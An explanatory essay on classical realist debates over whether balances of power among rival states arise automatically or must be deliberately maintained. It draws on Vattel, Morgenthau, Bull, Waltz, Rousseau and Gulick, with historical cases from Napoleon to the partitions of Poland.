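# Automatic and contrived balances of power in classical realist thought

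## What a balance of power is and what might keep it

The balance of power is one of the oldest concepts in the study of international relations. In its simplest form, it is a situation in which several states coexist and none is strong enough to rule the rest. Little (2007), in *The Balance of Power in International Relations*, traces the idea to historians and theorists who wrote about the Italian city-states of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. Scholars and diplomats have argued over it ever since.

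Some writers hold that balances of power appear by themselves, because every state reaches for power and the efforts check one another. Others hold that a balance lasts only where policymakers want one and know how to keep it. If the first view is right, rivals with no ruler over them can be greedy, short-sighted and hostile and still end up safe from domination. On the second view, they need both a motive to maintain the balance and a good deal of skill, and it is unclear whether every kind of rival (states now, perhaps groups of AI systems later) would have them.

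The classic definition comes from the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, who in 1758 described a balance of power as an arrangement of affairs in which no power can predominate absolutely and lay down the law to the others. The Australian theorist Hedley Bull adopted this definition almost unchanged in *The Anarchical Society* (1977).

The formula limits only the strongest power. Suppose that one state holds 40 per cent of the military strength in a region and three others hold 20 per cent each. The shares are unequal, but the large state still cannot dictate to its neighbours if they would stand together, since their combined 60 per cent outweighs its 40. If they would not stand together, the large state might come to dominate the region. Whether a balance exists therefore depends on what states would do as well as on their relative strength.

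The formula does not mention peace either. Defenders of the balance have often promised peace, or at least limited wars, but Campbell and Burns, in *Balance of Power*, cite Edmund Burke's complaint that it had caused "innumerable and fruitless wars". They add that, for critics like Burke, what a balance protected was liberty. Bull held a similar view. On the Saass22 Wiki, a site of reading notes, students summarising his chapter list three benefits that he credited to the balance: it had kept the system of states from turning into a world empire, local balances had protected weak states from absorption by strong ones, and both kinds of balance had given other institutions room to work. Peace is not among these benefits, and war is listed as one of the institutions.

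### One phrase, several meanings

Hans Morgenthau noted in a footnote to *Politics Among Nations* (1948), which became a standard American textbook, that he used "balance of power" in four senses. It could mean a policy aimed at a certain state of affairs, an actual state of affairs, an approximately equal distribution of power, or any distribution of power. Unless he qualified the term, he meant an actual state of affairs in which several nations have roughly equal power. This default sense is narrower than Vattel's, which the lopsided region described above would satisfy.

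Ordinary speech uses all four senses. A historian who writes that Britain "pursued the balance of power" means a policy. A BBC correspondent who reported that the balance of power was changing in China's favour, in a story that Little cites, meant only that shares of power were shifting. In this last sense, the balance of power can overwhelmingly favour one side, although that is close to the condition that Vattel's formula excludes.

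Confusing different meanings of "balance of power" leads to bad arguments. Power always has some distribution, which is trivially true. The claim that it always tends towards an even distribution is much larger and doubtful, and the claim that statesmen ought to work for one is different again. The political scientist Ernst Haas (1953), in *The Balance of Power*, noted that some modern writers easily moved from describing balancing to recommending it, perhaps without being aware of the switch. Campbell and Burns trace the doctrine's appeal to the same mixture of description and recommendation. Because a balance will come about anyway, it seems sensible to work towards it, and because people work towards it, it comes about more readily. This reasoning obscures how much the balance depends on people's efforts and how much would come about without them.

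Haas wrote his survey to clear up what he called "philological, semantic, and theoretical confusion". He separated eight meanings, which a student's summary in *Session 10* (2015) lists as distribution of power, equilibrium, hegemony, stability and peace, instability and war, power politics, a universal law of history, and a system or guide for policy. Some of these are opposites, since people have used the term for both equilibrium and hegemony, and for both peace and war. Haas then sorted the uses by whether people meant to describe, build a theory, advise governments or make propaganda, a step that another course summary, *Session 11* (2015), also records.

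The strict sense of "balance of power" can be rare in practice. Haas reports that Raymond Garthoff, a specialist on Soviet policy, examined 250 Soviet uses of balance-of-power expressions. In 136 of them the writer meant a general "relation of forces", especially in the class struggle, and in 87 a general distribution of power. Only 17 meant equilibrium, and 10 meant preponderance. Russian has separate expressions for most of these meanings, so a limited vocabulary cannot fully explain the loose usage.

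The phrase "balance of power" can be used precisely, although some critics have concluded that it is empty. Richard Cobden, the nineteenth-century campaigner for free trade, dismissed it as "mere words", and Frederick the Great had earlier called it an empty sound. Its eight meanings cause confusion, but a writer can pick one and keep to it, and Vattel's describes a condition that a region of rival states either meets or fails to meet. Little points out that Cobden himself elsewhere credited the balance of power with preserving the Austrian Empire, so he did not always treat the phrase as empty.

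### Rivals without a ruler

Balances of power exist under what scholars call anarchy, the absence of any authority above the actors. The term does not imply disorder. States under anarchy can trade, sign treaties and exchange ambassadors for decades, but they have no police force to call when a strong neighbour breaks an agreement. Campbell and Burns illustrate this by comparing the international balance with the checks and balances of the United States constitution. The branches of a government hold different kinds of power, all of which come from the people, who can take them back. States balance one another with the same kind of power, actual or potential military power, and no one has the authority to take it from them.

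A balance of power prevents hegemony, in which one actor is strong enough to dictate to all the others. Napoleon and Hitler both sought hegemony in Eurasia, and in Little's account both eventually lost to an overwhelming coalition. Little distinguishes this pattern from a more common one that doesn't require a would-be hegemon, in which some states form an alliance to advance their interests and others form a counter-alliance because they fear becoming its victims.

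A state can balance against a stronger power by arming itself or finding allies. Bandwagoning instead means joining the stronger side, as Italy did in June 1940 when it entered the war beside Germany with France close to defeat. Buck-passing means leaving other states to resist the stronger power. Campbell and Burns describe something like this around the Second World War, when the future allies quarrelled over how much each should contribute to the common cause before they had formed an alliance.

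States are tempted to stand aside because resisting a strong power is a burden, and the benefits go to everyone who fears that power. During the American Civil War, the European powers had reason to prefer a divided America, and the Confederacy hoped they would intervene, but none did. Campbell and Burns judge that none had enough interest in an American balance to justify the risks that intervention would have brought in Europe. A theory that balances form by themselves has to explain why states in this position would usually act, or why balances would form even if many did not.

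### Who has to want a balance

Andersen, in *The Balance of Power*, describes the concept as the idea that states strive "consciously or unconsciously" towards an equal distribution of power. The distinction between conscious and unconscious striving is important. Inis Claude, an American scholar of international organisation, examined it in *Power and International Relations* (1962), where he sorted theories of the balance by how much deliberate management their proponents thought it needed.

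In the automatic version, each state pursues its own ends, probably including superiority over its neighbours, and a balance results without anyone aiming for it, much as the dealings of buyers and sellers produce a market price. The semi-automatic version works mostly the same way but adds a balancer, a power outside the main rivalry that joins the weaker side to stop either side from winning. Britain is the usual example. In the manually operated version, the leading powers maintain the balance through statecraft and have to attend to it more or less continuously. Claude also asked what those operating the balance would need to succeed.

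Claude's book weighed the balance of power against collective security, in which all states undertake to oppose any aggressor, and against world government. In *The balance of power revisited*, Claude (1989) recalled that he had given all three a mixed review, and that an "irreverent attitude" to the balance was awkward for a young American scholar when the prevailing realism depended on it.

Other writers more clearly favor either the automatic or the contrived view. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the best-known modern argument that balances form without anyone intending them. The historian Edward Gulick is close to the opposite view. His *Europe's Classical Balance of Power* (1955) covers the struggle against Napoleon and the Congress of Vienna (1814–15), where the victors redrew the map of Europe. He treats equilibrium as an aim that statesmen held and had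 methods for pursuing.

Bull divided balances of power into two categories, fortuitous and contrived, where Claude used three. A fortuitous balance arises without any conscious effort to bring it about. Bull pictured the pure case as a moment of deadlock between two powers fighting to the death, each seeking total victory but temporarily unable to achieve it. A contrived balance results at least partly from the deliberate policy of one or both sides. When the two schemes are compared, any balance that relies on even a single balancer therefore counts as contrived.

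| Who aims at the balance | Claude's term | Bull's term |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Automatic | Fortuitous |
| One outside power, the balancer | Semi-automatic | Contrived |
| The leading powers generally | Manually operated | Contrived |

The top row fits less well than it appears to. The word "fortuitous" describes only how a balance arose, and Bull's deadlock could break tomorrow with nothing to restore it. An automatic balance would tend to return after being upset, through the same pursuit of self-interest. Someone who believes in automatic balances therefore needs a mechanism that keeps producing them, not just examples of fortuitous ones.

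A borderline case is a state that arms only to match a threatening neighbour and cares nothing for the rest of the system. Read literally, Bull's definition makes the resulting balance contrived, because a deliberate policy helped to produce it. But if the state wanted only its own safety, and would have taken superiority if it could, the balance is a by-product, and "automatic" seems the better word. The classification should depend on what the actors wanted, more than on whether they could see a balance forming.

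Actors' motives are hard to establish. A coalition against a conqueror tells us little about them, since both the automatic and the contrived accounts predict one. Speeches are not much better. The French historian Albert Sorel, whose view Haas reports, denied that diplomats deliberately chose balancing policies and took their talk of balance as a cover for the wish to be superior. Silence can mislead too. According to Campbell and Burns, Americans for most of the nineteenth century ignored a European balance on which their security ultimately depended. This shows that a distant beneficiary did not need to think about the balance, but not that nobody in Europe was working to maintain it. Better evidence would come from states that could have taken more but held back for the sake of the balance, or from conquerors who succeeded because nobody organised resistance.

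Bull thought conscious effort mattered a great deal. He belonged to the English School, a group of scholars who argue that states can form a society with common rules and institutions even under anarchy, and he counted the balance among those institutions. In a foreword to the 2002 edition of Bull's book, Andrew Hurrell writes that Bull saw the balance as a "conscious and continuing shared practice" whose ground rules the participants debate. Bull told an audience in 1979 that he was not a realist, but he shared the realists' respect for power. On Hurrell's reading, he held that international law and organisations would have no real foundation without a balance.

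### Morgenthau on both sides

Morgenthau is the obvious candidate for the automatic camp because he treats the balance as necessary, and a necessary balance should not need anyone to maintain it. He was a classical realist, one of the mid-century writers who saw international politics as a struggle for power and traced that struggle largely to human nature. The 1973 edition of his textbook, the last he revised, presents the balance as what Little (2014), in *Hans J. Morgenthau's Politics Among Nations*, calls "a necessary outgrowth of power politics".

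Yet Morgenthau's full statement of the thesis says that when several nations strive for power, the necessary result is both a balance and policies that aim to preserve it. The policies fit awkwardly with the idea of an automatic balance. They could be as inevitable as the balance itself, but then people would be producing the balance intentionally, and it would no longer resemble a market price.

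Other parts of his thought support this view more strongly. Lebow, in *Hans J. Morgenthau*, argues that Morgenthau thought success in foreign policy depended more on the quality of diplomacy than on military and other capabilities, and that Waltz and his followers removed such tensions to make the theory more scientific. Morgenthau also held that a moral consensus on shared standards had once kept rival rulers from pressing their advantage without limit. Little therefore places him partly with the English School. He calls the view of most American realists "adversarial", because in it each great power tries to shift the distribution of power in its own favour to survive. He calls the English School's view "associational", because in it the great powers accept a collective responsibility for keeping the balance, and he finds this view in Morgenthau as well. Readers can find support for both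 automatic and contrived balances in the same book, so citing Morgenthau cannot decide between them.

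## How a balance could form without anyone aiming at it

The belief that balances arise on their own is much older than the academic study of international relations. Jean-Jacques Rousseau stated it at length in *A Lasting Peace*, an essay on uniting Europe in a federation. In his view, nobody had designed the European balance or deliberately done anything to maintain it. Princes too weak to overturn it claimed to be preserving it, which made their selfishness look respectable. The balance supported itself, and if it gave way on one side it would soon recover on another.

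Spector (2008) finds it difficult to assess how much of this is Rousseau's own thinking. *Rousseau on War* says the essay was written in 1756 and published in 1761, and describes it as a very free treatment of a long work by the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, although the essay is presented as only a summary. The argument is meant to rule out every way a conqueror might succeed.

### Why no prince could conquer Europe

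Rousseau started from the premise that no European ruler was much stronger than the others, then went through a would-be conqueror's options. The conqueror could not raise an army larger than everyone else's combined. If his troops were better trained, he would have fewer of them, and training was becoming the same everywhere. Money would give him no advantage, because every state had access to it. A sudden attack would run into famine or fortresses, while a slow advance would give his enemies time to unite. He also could not divide his rivals and defeat them one at a time, because even the stupidest prince knew the traditional maxims of European politics, which warned against letting this happen.

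Rousseau claimed that a league of conquerors would also fail, because any two or three princes together held less than half the strength of Europe and the rest would certainly combine against them. Even if the league had some success, its members would quarrel over the spoils, and whoever got the smallest share would begin to resist the others.

The balance also had two lasting supports. Mountains, seas and rivers seemed to have fixed the number and size of Europe's nations. The other support was the Holy Roman Empire, which Rousseau called the Germanic Body, a loose union of German states in the middle of the continent. It was too large and warlike for anyone to conquer easily, and its constitution left it without the means or the will to conquer others. He thought the balance of Europe would never break as long as that constitution lasted.

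These details make the balance look less automatic than Rousseau's opening claim suggests. The Empire's constitution owed much to the 1648 Peace of Westphalia, which diplomats had spent years negotiating. Rousseau's other princes watch carefully for a conqueror and share a maxim about how to deal with one. Earlier in the essay, he describes the balance as the inevitable result of the religion, customs, law and commerce that Europeans had in common. The argument supports the narrower conclusion that nobody had to want a balance, because each prince only had to notice a danger to himself and remember the shared maxim.

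Rousseau thought that Europe's states survived under such a balance but did not have peace, and armies still ravaged their people. He compared the wars to waves that constantly trouble the surface of the sea without changing its level. He thought that ending the wars would take human wisdom, in the form of a federation. The balance made his federation more feasible because no member would be strong enough to overpower the rest.

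David Hume used similar reasoning about ancient Greece in his essay *Of the Balance of Power*. He concluded that the balance was "of itself sufficiently secured" because each republic had few inhabitants compared with the whole, sieges were very difficult, and the citizens were brave and disciplined. This explanation, like Rousseau's, rests on circumstances that can change. Rousseau considered any sweeping revolution in Europe impossible, but within half a century revolutionary France had raised armies larger than its neighbours expected, and the Holy Roman Empire ended in 1806.

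### The comparison with markets

The historian A. J. P. Taylor gave the automatic view its best-known modern phrasing. In *International Relations*, Taylor (1962) argues that the European balance was most perfect in the last thirty years of the nineteenth century, when none of the five great powers could dominate the others. It took on "the appearance of a natural law, self-operating and self-adjusting". In his view, this happened because the powers disliked each other too much to form a dominant group. France and Germany were irreconcilable. Austria-Hungary and Russia, rivals in the Balkans, were too, though less persistently.

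This balance is a good example of one that nobody intended. In Taylor's account, the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 started as a French attempt to stop the unification of Germany. The attempt failed, and the war ended France's predominance but did not yet make Germany predominant. Austria-Hungary had prepared to enter on the French side, but only after French victories, which never came. A balance therefore formed even though Austria-Hungary had planned to join the winner, which is the opposite of balancing. The episode is weaker evidence that a balance can repair itself, because Taylor's explanation depends on particular quarrels. If France and Germany had reconciled, the balance would have lost one of its main supports.

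In an earlier book, *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe* (1954), Taylor had compared the balance of power with the laws of economics. Nineteenth-century liberals believed that if every man followed his own interest, all would prosper. Likewise, it seemed that if every state followed its own interest, the balance of power would make them all secure.

The comparison with a market shows how a balance could form automatically. When bread is scarce, its price rises, bakers bake more to earn more, and the shortage eases although no baker set out to end it. Likewise, when one state becomes dangerously strong, its neighbours fear it and arm or find allies to protect themselves. Its lead shrinks, even if none of them cares about equilibrium.

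The comparison with markets has limits. Many markets have so many sellers that one can fail without much effect on the price. Five great powers are more like an oligopoly, a market with a handful of sellers, where one firm's bad decision can affect everyone. A conquered state may also be gone for good, whereas new firms can replace bankrupt ones. Finally, competition can end in monopoly. Governments pass antitrust laws to prevent this, but under anarchy there is no government above the states to keep one of them from dominating the rest.

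### From the struggle for power to the wish to survive

Morgenthau called the balance a "natural and inevitable outgrowth" of the struggle for power. He saw it as one case of a general principle, which also applied to living bodies, economies and constitutions, that a system of independent parts recovers its equilibrium after a disturbance. In the simplest case, one nation tries to dominate another, the other builds up its strength in response, and the contest continues until one of them gives way or they fight. In a second case, two strong nations both want to control a weaker third. Neither can let the other have it, so the weak nation keeps its independence even if both would prefer to end it.

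Morgenthau argued that nobody can measure power exactly, so a nation that wants to be safe from its rivals has to aim for superiority rather than equality, to leave a margin for error. A balance forms when all the nations seek superiority and none achieves it.

This account assumes a widespread drive for power. Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* assumes much less. Waltz argues that balance-of-power politics will prevail wherever the order is anarchic and the units in it wish to survive. States may want more than survival, even to rule the world, but the theory does not need them to. Waltz assumes that most states seek survival most of the time, and allows that some might value other things more and might, for example, choose to merge with a neighbour.

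Waltz reasoned from these two requirements roughly as follows. Under anarchy, nobody will reliably rescue a state that is losing ground, so each has to look after itself. It can make internal efforts, such as building up its economy and army, or external ones, such as strengthening its own alliance and weakening the opposing one. States that do this badly suffer for it, and competition and imitation push the rest towards what works. If they are free to choose, weaker states will tend to join the weaker of two coalitions, because the stronger one is the greater threat to them. Waltz added that this holds only if the weaker coalition can become strong enough to deter an attack.

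Waltz argued that two powers can balance each other through internal efforts alone, as the United States and the Soviet Union largely did during the Cold War. Many writers had concluded that a balance of power requires at least three states, because alliances do.

### Three claims in one word

People who call a balance "automatic" may mean that nobody intends it, that producing it takes no skill, or that it always returns after it breaks down. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

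A balance can be unintended and still require great skill. Suppose several rulers each scheme brilliantly for supremacy and block one another at every turn. None of them wants a balance, but the balance might collapse if a fool replaced one of them. Skill is unnecessary only if the system can absorb large mistakes, or can remove the states that make them without making a conqueror too strong.

A balance can also be unintended and easy to keep, yet never return once it has broken down. Rousseau's reliance on the Germanic Body allows for this possibility, although he said that the balance would restore itself. Waltz was more careful, claiming only that states would restore a disrupted balance in one way or another, not that any particular balance would last. He did not assume that states have much skill, only that they use the means available more or less sensibly.

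Little describes one way a balance could persist without much fighting. If every great power expects the others to unite against a bid for hegemony, none has much incentive to make one, and balance of power theory becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. Rulers in this account don't need to value the balance, but they do need to foresee how other states will react, and they can get this wrong, as Napoleon and Hitler did.

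### An illustration with five powers

A made-up example shows how some of the three claims can hold when others fail. Suppose a region contains five powers, A to E, with strengths of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10. Allies can add their strengths together, the larger total wins, and a conqueror gains the full strength of any power it absorbs. A wants to rule the region.

| Stage | A's strength | Remaining rivals | Pairs of rivals that outweigh A |
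|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | B 25, C 20, D 15, E 10 | B+C, B+D, B+E, C+D |
| A has absorbed E | 40 | B 25, C 20, D 15 | B+C |
| A has also absorbed D | 55 | B 25, C 20 | None |

After A absorbs E, B and C together can still stop it, with 45 against 40. If each fears being next and sees that it cannot resist alone, they have reason enough to join forces, even if they do not care about equilibrium or about D. The result would be a balance that neither was aiming at.

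If B and C wait while A absorbs D, they will face 55 with 45, and no alliance can make up the difference. They could still arm, but they would have to increase their combined strength by more than 22 per cent even if A added nothing to its own, and A has no reason to give them time. The same thing happens without a war if D joins A out of fear. Self-interest may then also work against the balance, because C may prefer terms from A to a probable defeat beside B. Waltz's condition that the coalition be strong enough excludes this situation.

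The incentives to oppose A are slightly better than they look. At the start, four different pairs could stop A, so each power can hope that others will do it. Once A has absorbed E, B and C each know that no coalition can win without them. Neither can then leave the task to others, which supports the automatic view. But they have only one chance left to stop A, and they have to recognise that.

The outcome also depends heavily on how much a conqueror gains from its conquests. If A can use only half the strength of the powers it absorbs, then after taking both E and D it has 42.5, and B and C can still outweigh it with 45. If A instead gains their full strength, but fortresses make each defender's strength count for a quarter more, B and C have 56.25 against A's 55. Rousseau's fortresses and Hume's difficult sieges matter because they help the balance survive mistakes that could destroy it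 where conquest is easy and profitable.

Rousseau's arithmetic about leagues does not hold in this region. A and B start with 55 between them, more than half of the total, and could conquer the others together. The other three would have to hope that A and B would quarrel over the spoils, as Rousseau predicted such allies always would, early enough to save them.

### Results and intentions

Waltz thought that people who held the contrived view of the balance saw a result and wrongly inferred that someone must have intended it. He found this mistake in a long line of writers, including Hume, who treated preserving the balance as a maxim of prudent politics. Waltz accepted that it might be a good maxim, but it does not follow that states have to obey it for a balance to exist, any more than bakers have to study shortages for people to get bread. In Waltz's theory, balances tend to form whether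 states aim at balance or at universal domination.

Waltz also thought his opponents' reasoning was circular. If a balance can exist only where states aim at one, then every balance counts as evidence that they did and every collapse as evidence that they stopped, so no outcome could prove the theory wrong. And if states keep the balance by following rules, as the political scientist Morton Kaplan proposed, someone has to explain why they agreed on the rules and continue to obey them. That explanation would also account for the balance, so a separate theory of it would be unnecessary.

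The objection succeeds against anyone who infers a policy of balance from the existence of a balance, but it doesn't show that such policies make no difference. Waltz's claim that balances form whatever states are aiming at needs evidence of its own. In the five-power example, it holds only if B and C act in time, and they would be more likely to do so if they had a settled policy of opposing any power that reached 40.

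Waltz's version has a related problem. He denied that his theory could explain the policies of particular states, and compared this demand to asking the theory of gravity to explain the path of a falling leaf. So a state that fails to balance does not refute the theory, which predicts only that the state will probably suffer. A balance that never returned would refute it, but the theory sets no deadline for the return. Waltz also accepts, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, that a theory no longer applies if the conditions it assumes have changed. If A conquered everyone, the region would have a single government and anarchy would be over, so the theory, including its prediction that lost balances return, would cease to apply without having been wrong.

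### The dispute over an "iron law"

Morgenthau was more exposed on this point than Waltz, because he wrote about politics in terms of laws and also gave advice. He once called it an "iron law" of international politics that legal obligations must yield to the national interest, yet he criticised American leaders for neglecting that interest. Robert Tucker took up this conflict in a review article, *Professor Morgenthau's Theory of Political "Realism"* (1952). There is no point in urging states to follow a law they cannot help following, and if they can break it, it isn't a law in the sense in which physics has laws.

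Tucker thought that some of Morgenthau's laws avoided this difficulty only by becoming empty. The claim that all human action comes from egotism explains nothing, because it cannot describe any differences in how people behave. Tucker thought the thesis that the desire for power always determines what states do was at times just as meaningless. He also thought Morgenthau was unwilling to reformulate the laws because doing so would undercut the analysis's claim to be scientific.

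Claude made a similar charge about the balance of power itself. In *Deconstructing the balance of power* (1989), Little describes him as very critical of the explanations that both Taylor and Morgenthau built on the balance. Morgenthau called balancing policies inevitable among sovereign states but also discussed states that failed to pursue them. In Claude's view, a policy that a government can decline to adopt may be wise, but it is not inevitable.

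Morgenthau's answer appears in the statement of principles that he added to *Politics Among Nations* in 1954, after Tucker's article and before Claude's book. He wrote that the laws of politics do not depend on our preferences and that people who challenge them risk failure. On this reading, they resemble the laws of health, which few people can ignore for long. He also conceded that a perfect balance-of-power policy hardly ever exists in reality. He was offering a rational theory, and he thought we should judge actual policies by how close they come to its ideal.

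Both replies are reasonable, but they give up much of what made the balance seem automatic. A law that imprudent states will be punished does not guarantee a balance, because the punishment may be the loss of it. If B and C wait too long, they are punished with A's hegemony. The appeal to a rational ideal gives up even more. If balancing is what a rational statesman would do, then a balance depends on having enough rational statesmen, and the theory becomes advice on how to be one.

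### Bull's denial of an inevitable tendency

In *Realism, Idealism and International Politics*, Griffiths (1992) argues that neither Morgenthau nor Waltz should be called a realist. He uses the political theorist Robert Berki's definition, in which realistic thinking treats politics as an interplay of necessity and freedom, while idealism treats one of the two as the whole of reality. Griffiths therefore calls Waltz a "complacent" idealist and Morgenthau a "nostalgic" one. He considers Bull closer to realism in Berki's sense, and Bull's treatment of the balance does leave more room for choice.

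Critics object that balance-of-power theory wrongly assumes that all states try to maximise their power. In *The Anarchical Society*, Bull agreed that not all states do. When governments decide how much to spend on armies, embassies and foreign aid, or whether to join an alliance or a war, they often reject the option that would make their country more powerful. The United States between the world wars and Japan after its post-war recovery could have played major roles but preferred smaller ones. Bull therefore claimed only that states need to maintain a balance if they want international order to last, not that a balance inevitably tends to arise. He added that states often disregard this need.

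These examples weaken Morgenthau's argument more than Waltz's, because Waltz never required states to maximise power. Waltz could say that two oceans protected America and America protected Japan, so neither had to do more in order to survive. But this reply also shows how a wish to survive can fail to produce a balance. A state that feels safe may let a distant rival grow from 30 to 40 and discover later that it was not safe. It may want to survive as much as ever but misjudge the danger, or see the danger and decide that resisting early would be too burdensome.

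Bull's fortuitous balance, the deadlock between two powers fighting to the death, illustrates the same disagreement. Suppose each side has a strength of 50 and one then acquires a better gun, which raises its strength to 60. Waltz would expect the weaker side to copy the gun or spend more on its army to survive. Bull would call the resulting balance contrived, which is only a difference of labels. They disagree in substance about how far anyone can count on the weaker side to make the effort in time, and Bull thought states let such chances pass too often for a balance to be inevitable.

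## Gulick's rules for deliberate balancing

Bull thought states often neglect the balance of power. The most systematic instructions for maintaining it are in Gulick's *Europe's classical balance of power* (1955). Gulick reconstructed the rules from the assumptions of European writers and the conduct of European diplomats, and arranged them as assumptions, aims and means.

The assumptions Gulick identified rule out an automatic balance. *Gulick* (2008), a reader's chapter notes, quotes him as finding that writers on the subject took for granted that people could measure power, balance it once they had measured it, and keep the system of states going through "human analysis, direction, and action". Rousseau's princes, by contrast, needed only to recognise danger and share one maxim.

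Gulick also examined the assumption that states are fairly alike, so that they share practices and can predict one another. He thought that dissimilarity would cripple a balance without destroying it. He also thought that a minister in 1750 or 1815 who knew the size of a foreign state's army, its commander and its ruler's wealth could probably estimate that state's power better than a minister of the 1950s could. This may be true, but it is a weak reply to Morgenthau's argument that nobody can measure power exactly. Kaplan (1961), in *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics*, makes a point similar to Morgenthau's by comparison with economics, noting that states have no unit for measuring their capabilities as firms have money.

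Gulick held that the basic aim of balancing was the survival of independent states. A state could best preserve itself by preserving the whole system, which meant preventing any one state from dominating it. He counts war among the means of balancing, so peace can't be the overriding goal. Schroeder (1975), in *The "Balance of Power" System*, instead presents equilibrium as the best way both to prevent violent conflict and to protect independence. The two versions agree except when a state must either fight or accept a hegemon, in which case Gulick's rules require it to fight.

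"The survival of independent states" could mean that every state should survive or only that there should always be several. Gulick's means look quite different depending on which he intended.

### Watching, allying and changing sides

Gulick thought that the means followed from the assumptions and aims much as theorems follow from Euclid's axioms. But unlike Euclid's theorems, Gulick's means often conflict with one another. For example, a minister who stays free to change sides is not a dependable coalition member.

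Vigilance comes first, because foreign ministers cannot correct an imbalance they have not noticed. They have to watch any state whose power is growing, including a friendly one. They lack the help that American leaders arranged at home by setting public servants to check one another, which Campbell and Burns observe makes vigilance less demanding.

Vigilance may even lead a government to hope that its enemy survives. *A Breakfast for Bonaparte* takes its title from a letter that the former president Thomas Jefferson wrote on 1 January 1814, when the United States was at war with Britain. Jefferson argued that no American should want Napoleon to conquer Russia and with it the whole continent, because Britain would then be "but a breakfast" and Napoleon could send an army to America in British ships. The reasoning was sound, but the more immediate quarrel with Britain decided American policy,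 and the war continued for most of that year.

A minister who wants to act against a danger needs allies, and he may have to set aside old enmities to get them. Gulick calls this the need for mobility. In 1812 Austria and Prussia both supplied troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia. After the campaign destroyed most of his army, Prussia changed sides early in 1813 and Austria followed in August, although Napoleon had married the Austrian emperor's daughter. In October the allies beat him at Leipzig. Had Austria and Prussia felt bound by their earlier treaties, Russia would have had far less help on land.

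The same freedom had let both of them join the stronger side in the first place. Freedom to change sides helps maintain a balance only if states use it to join the weaker side, and in the eighteenth century they often did the opposite. In *Territory and Commitment*, Slantchev (2005) describes states that re-entered wars to take land from exhausted neighbours, changed allies as their prospects changed, and commonly joined the stronger party to rob the weaker. He cites a historian who judged that the War of the Austrian Succession (1740–48) might have ended in any of its years but for this opportunism. Settlements don't last when every state is free to change sides, because none can rely on another's promises.

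Joachim Murat, Napoleon's brother-in-law and king of Naples, deserted Napoleon in return for an Austrian guarantee of his throne. Metternich and Castlereagh, the Austrian and British foreign ministers, later needed French support on other questions, and the restored French king detested Murat, so they secretly agreed to sacrifice him. In Slantchev's account, only Murat's return to Napoleon's side in 1815 saved the two ministers from exposure.

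Intervention is the means least compatible with the aim of independence. A government enters a quarrel that is not its own, or imposes a result on another country, because the outcome would shift the distribution of power. Intervention can sometimes create an independent state. The peacemakers of 1815 joined Belgium to the Dutch kingdom as a barrier against France, but the union broke down within fifteen years. Britain and France then imposed Belgian independence against the wishes of Austria and Prussia. The settlement survived because Belgium stayed neutral and France did not annex it. But a power that claims a right to intervene to preserve the balance usually decides for itself when intervention is necessary, and weaker states cannot appeal the decision.

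Gulick's list also includes holding the balance, the job of the balancer.

### Compensation and the partitions of Poland

Compensation means that when one state gains, the others receive something of similar value. Slantchev calls compensation and the exchange of territories the key to eighteenth-century diplomacy. The minister has to see that a rival is about to gain, estimate how much, and find an equivalent, preferably without a war. Rulers collected provinces they had little use for because they might need them later as bargaining chips.

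The equivalent has to come from someone, and in 1772 it came from Poland. Russian victories over the Ottoman Empire had alarmed Austria, and Frederick the Great of Prussia promoted a settlement in which all three powers would take Polish land. By common modern estimates, Russia took about 92,000 square kilometres with 1.3 million people, Austria about 82,000 with more than 2.6 million, and Prussia only 36,000 with some 600,000. Prussia's share was the smallest, but it joined the kingdom's eastern and central provinces, whose separation, as Slantchev notes, had practically guaranteed that Prussia would expand at Polish expense. It also gave Prussia control of the lower Vistula, the main route for Polish trade. Russia therefore gained most by area, Austria by population and Prussia by position.

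Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and in 1795 all three powers divided what remained. Poland disappeared from the map.

The partitions were compatible with a balance by Vattel's test, since none of the three powers could dictate to the other two. They failed to meet Gulick's basic aim if that aim covers every independent state. A defender can answer that the point was to preserve the system, and that a war among Austria, Prussia and Russia might have destroyed more than Poland. This argument is serious, but it depends on such a war having been likely, and it gives any small state good reason to fear the balance. Little reports that some Americans had this fear before independence, worrying that the European powers would partition their new state as they had Poland.

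Partition also weakens the balance among the states that profit from it, even if they divide the spoils fairly. For example, A, B and C in the previous section's five-power region might partition D and E in proportion to their own strength.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Pairs of rivals that outweigh A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before partition | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | B+C, B+D, B+E, C+D |
| After partition | 40 | 33.3 | 26.7 | – | – | B+C |

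Compensation leaves the three survivors in the same ratio as before, so none has lost ground to the others. But it also removes states that could have joined a coalition, which makes one harder to form. Before the partition, four different pairs could have stopped A, and now only one can. If B and C quarrel, or A buys one of them off, no other state is left to help.

Something like this happened in 1795, when Prussia left the war against revolutionary France, partly out of concern for its share of Poland. Ferrero (1941), in *The Reconstruction of Europe*, attributes the later collapse of the European balance partly to Napoleon's destruction of a large number of small and medium states. The eastern powers had been doing the same thing to preserve a balance, but three of them shared the gains, whereas Napoleon took his for France and its clients.

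### Coalition, war and the terms for France

A coalition in Gulick's sense is much larger than an ordinary alliance because it unites most of the system against a single power. Its members have to agree on who the enemy is and keep agreeing until they win. At Chaumont in March 1814, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and to make no separate peace. They meant the alliance to last for twenty years. These promises suggest they feared that the coalition would fail as earlier ones had, with Napoleon defeating or bribing one member at a time.

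Gulick treats war as a last resort. It fails if the coalition loses, but it can also fail if the coalition destroys the would-be hegemon, because this may only clear the way for the coalition's own strongest member. Gulick therefore pairs war with moderation, which he lists under the preservation of the system's components. The victor has to see its beaten enemy as a state it may need later.

Early in 1814 Tsar Alexander of Russia made demands that included putting a Russian general in charge of France. Slantchev argues that such terms would have made France a second-rate power and left Austria exposed to Russian pressure. Metternich and Castlereagh saw this danger clearly. The first peace treaty, in May, let France keep its borders of 1792 and charged it no indemnity.

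Napoleon escaped from exile in February 1815 and in March landed in France, where much of the army joined him. After Waterloo the allies made a second treaty that returned France to its 1790 borders, imposed an indemnity of 700 million francs and stationed an occupying army there at French expense. The army left in 1818, ahead of schedule. Slantchev calls the terms remarkably generous, given the destruction France had caused.

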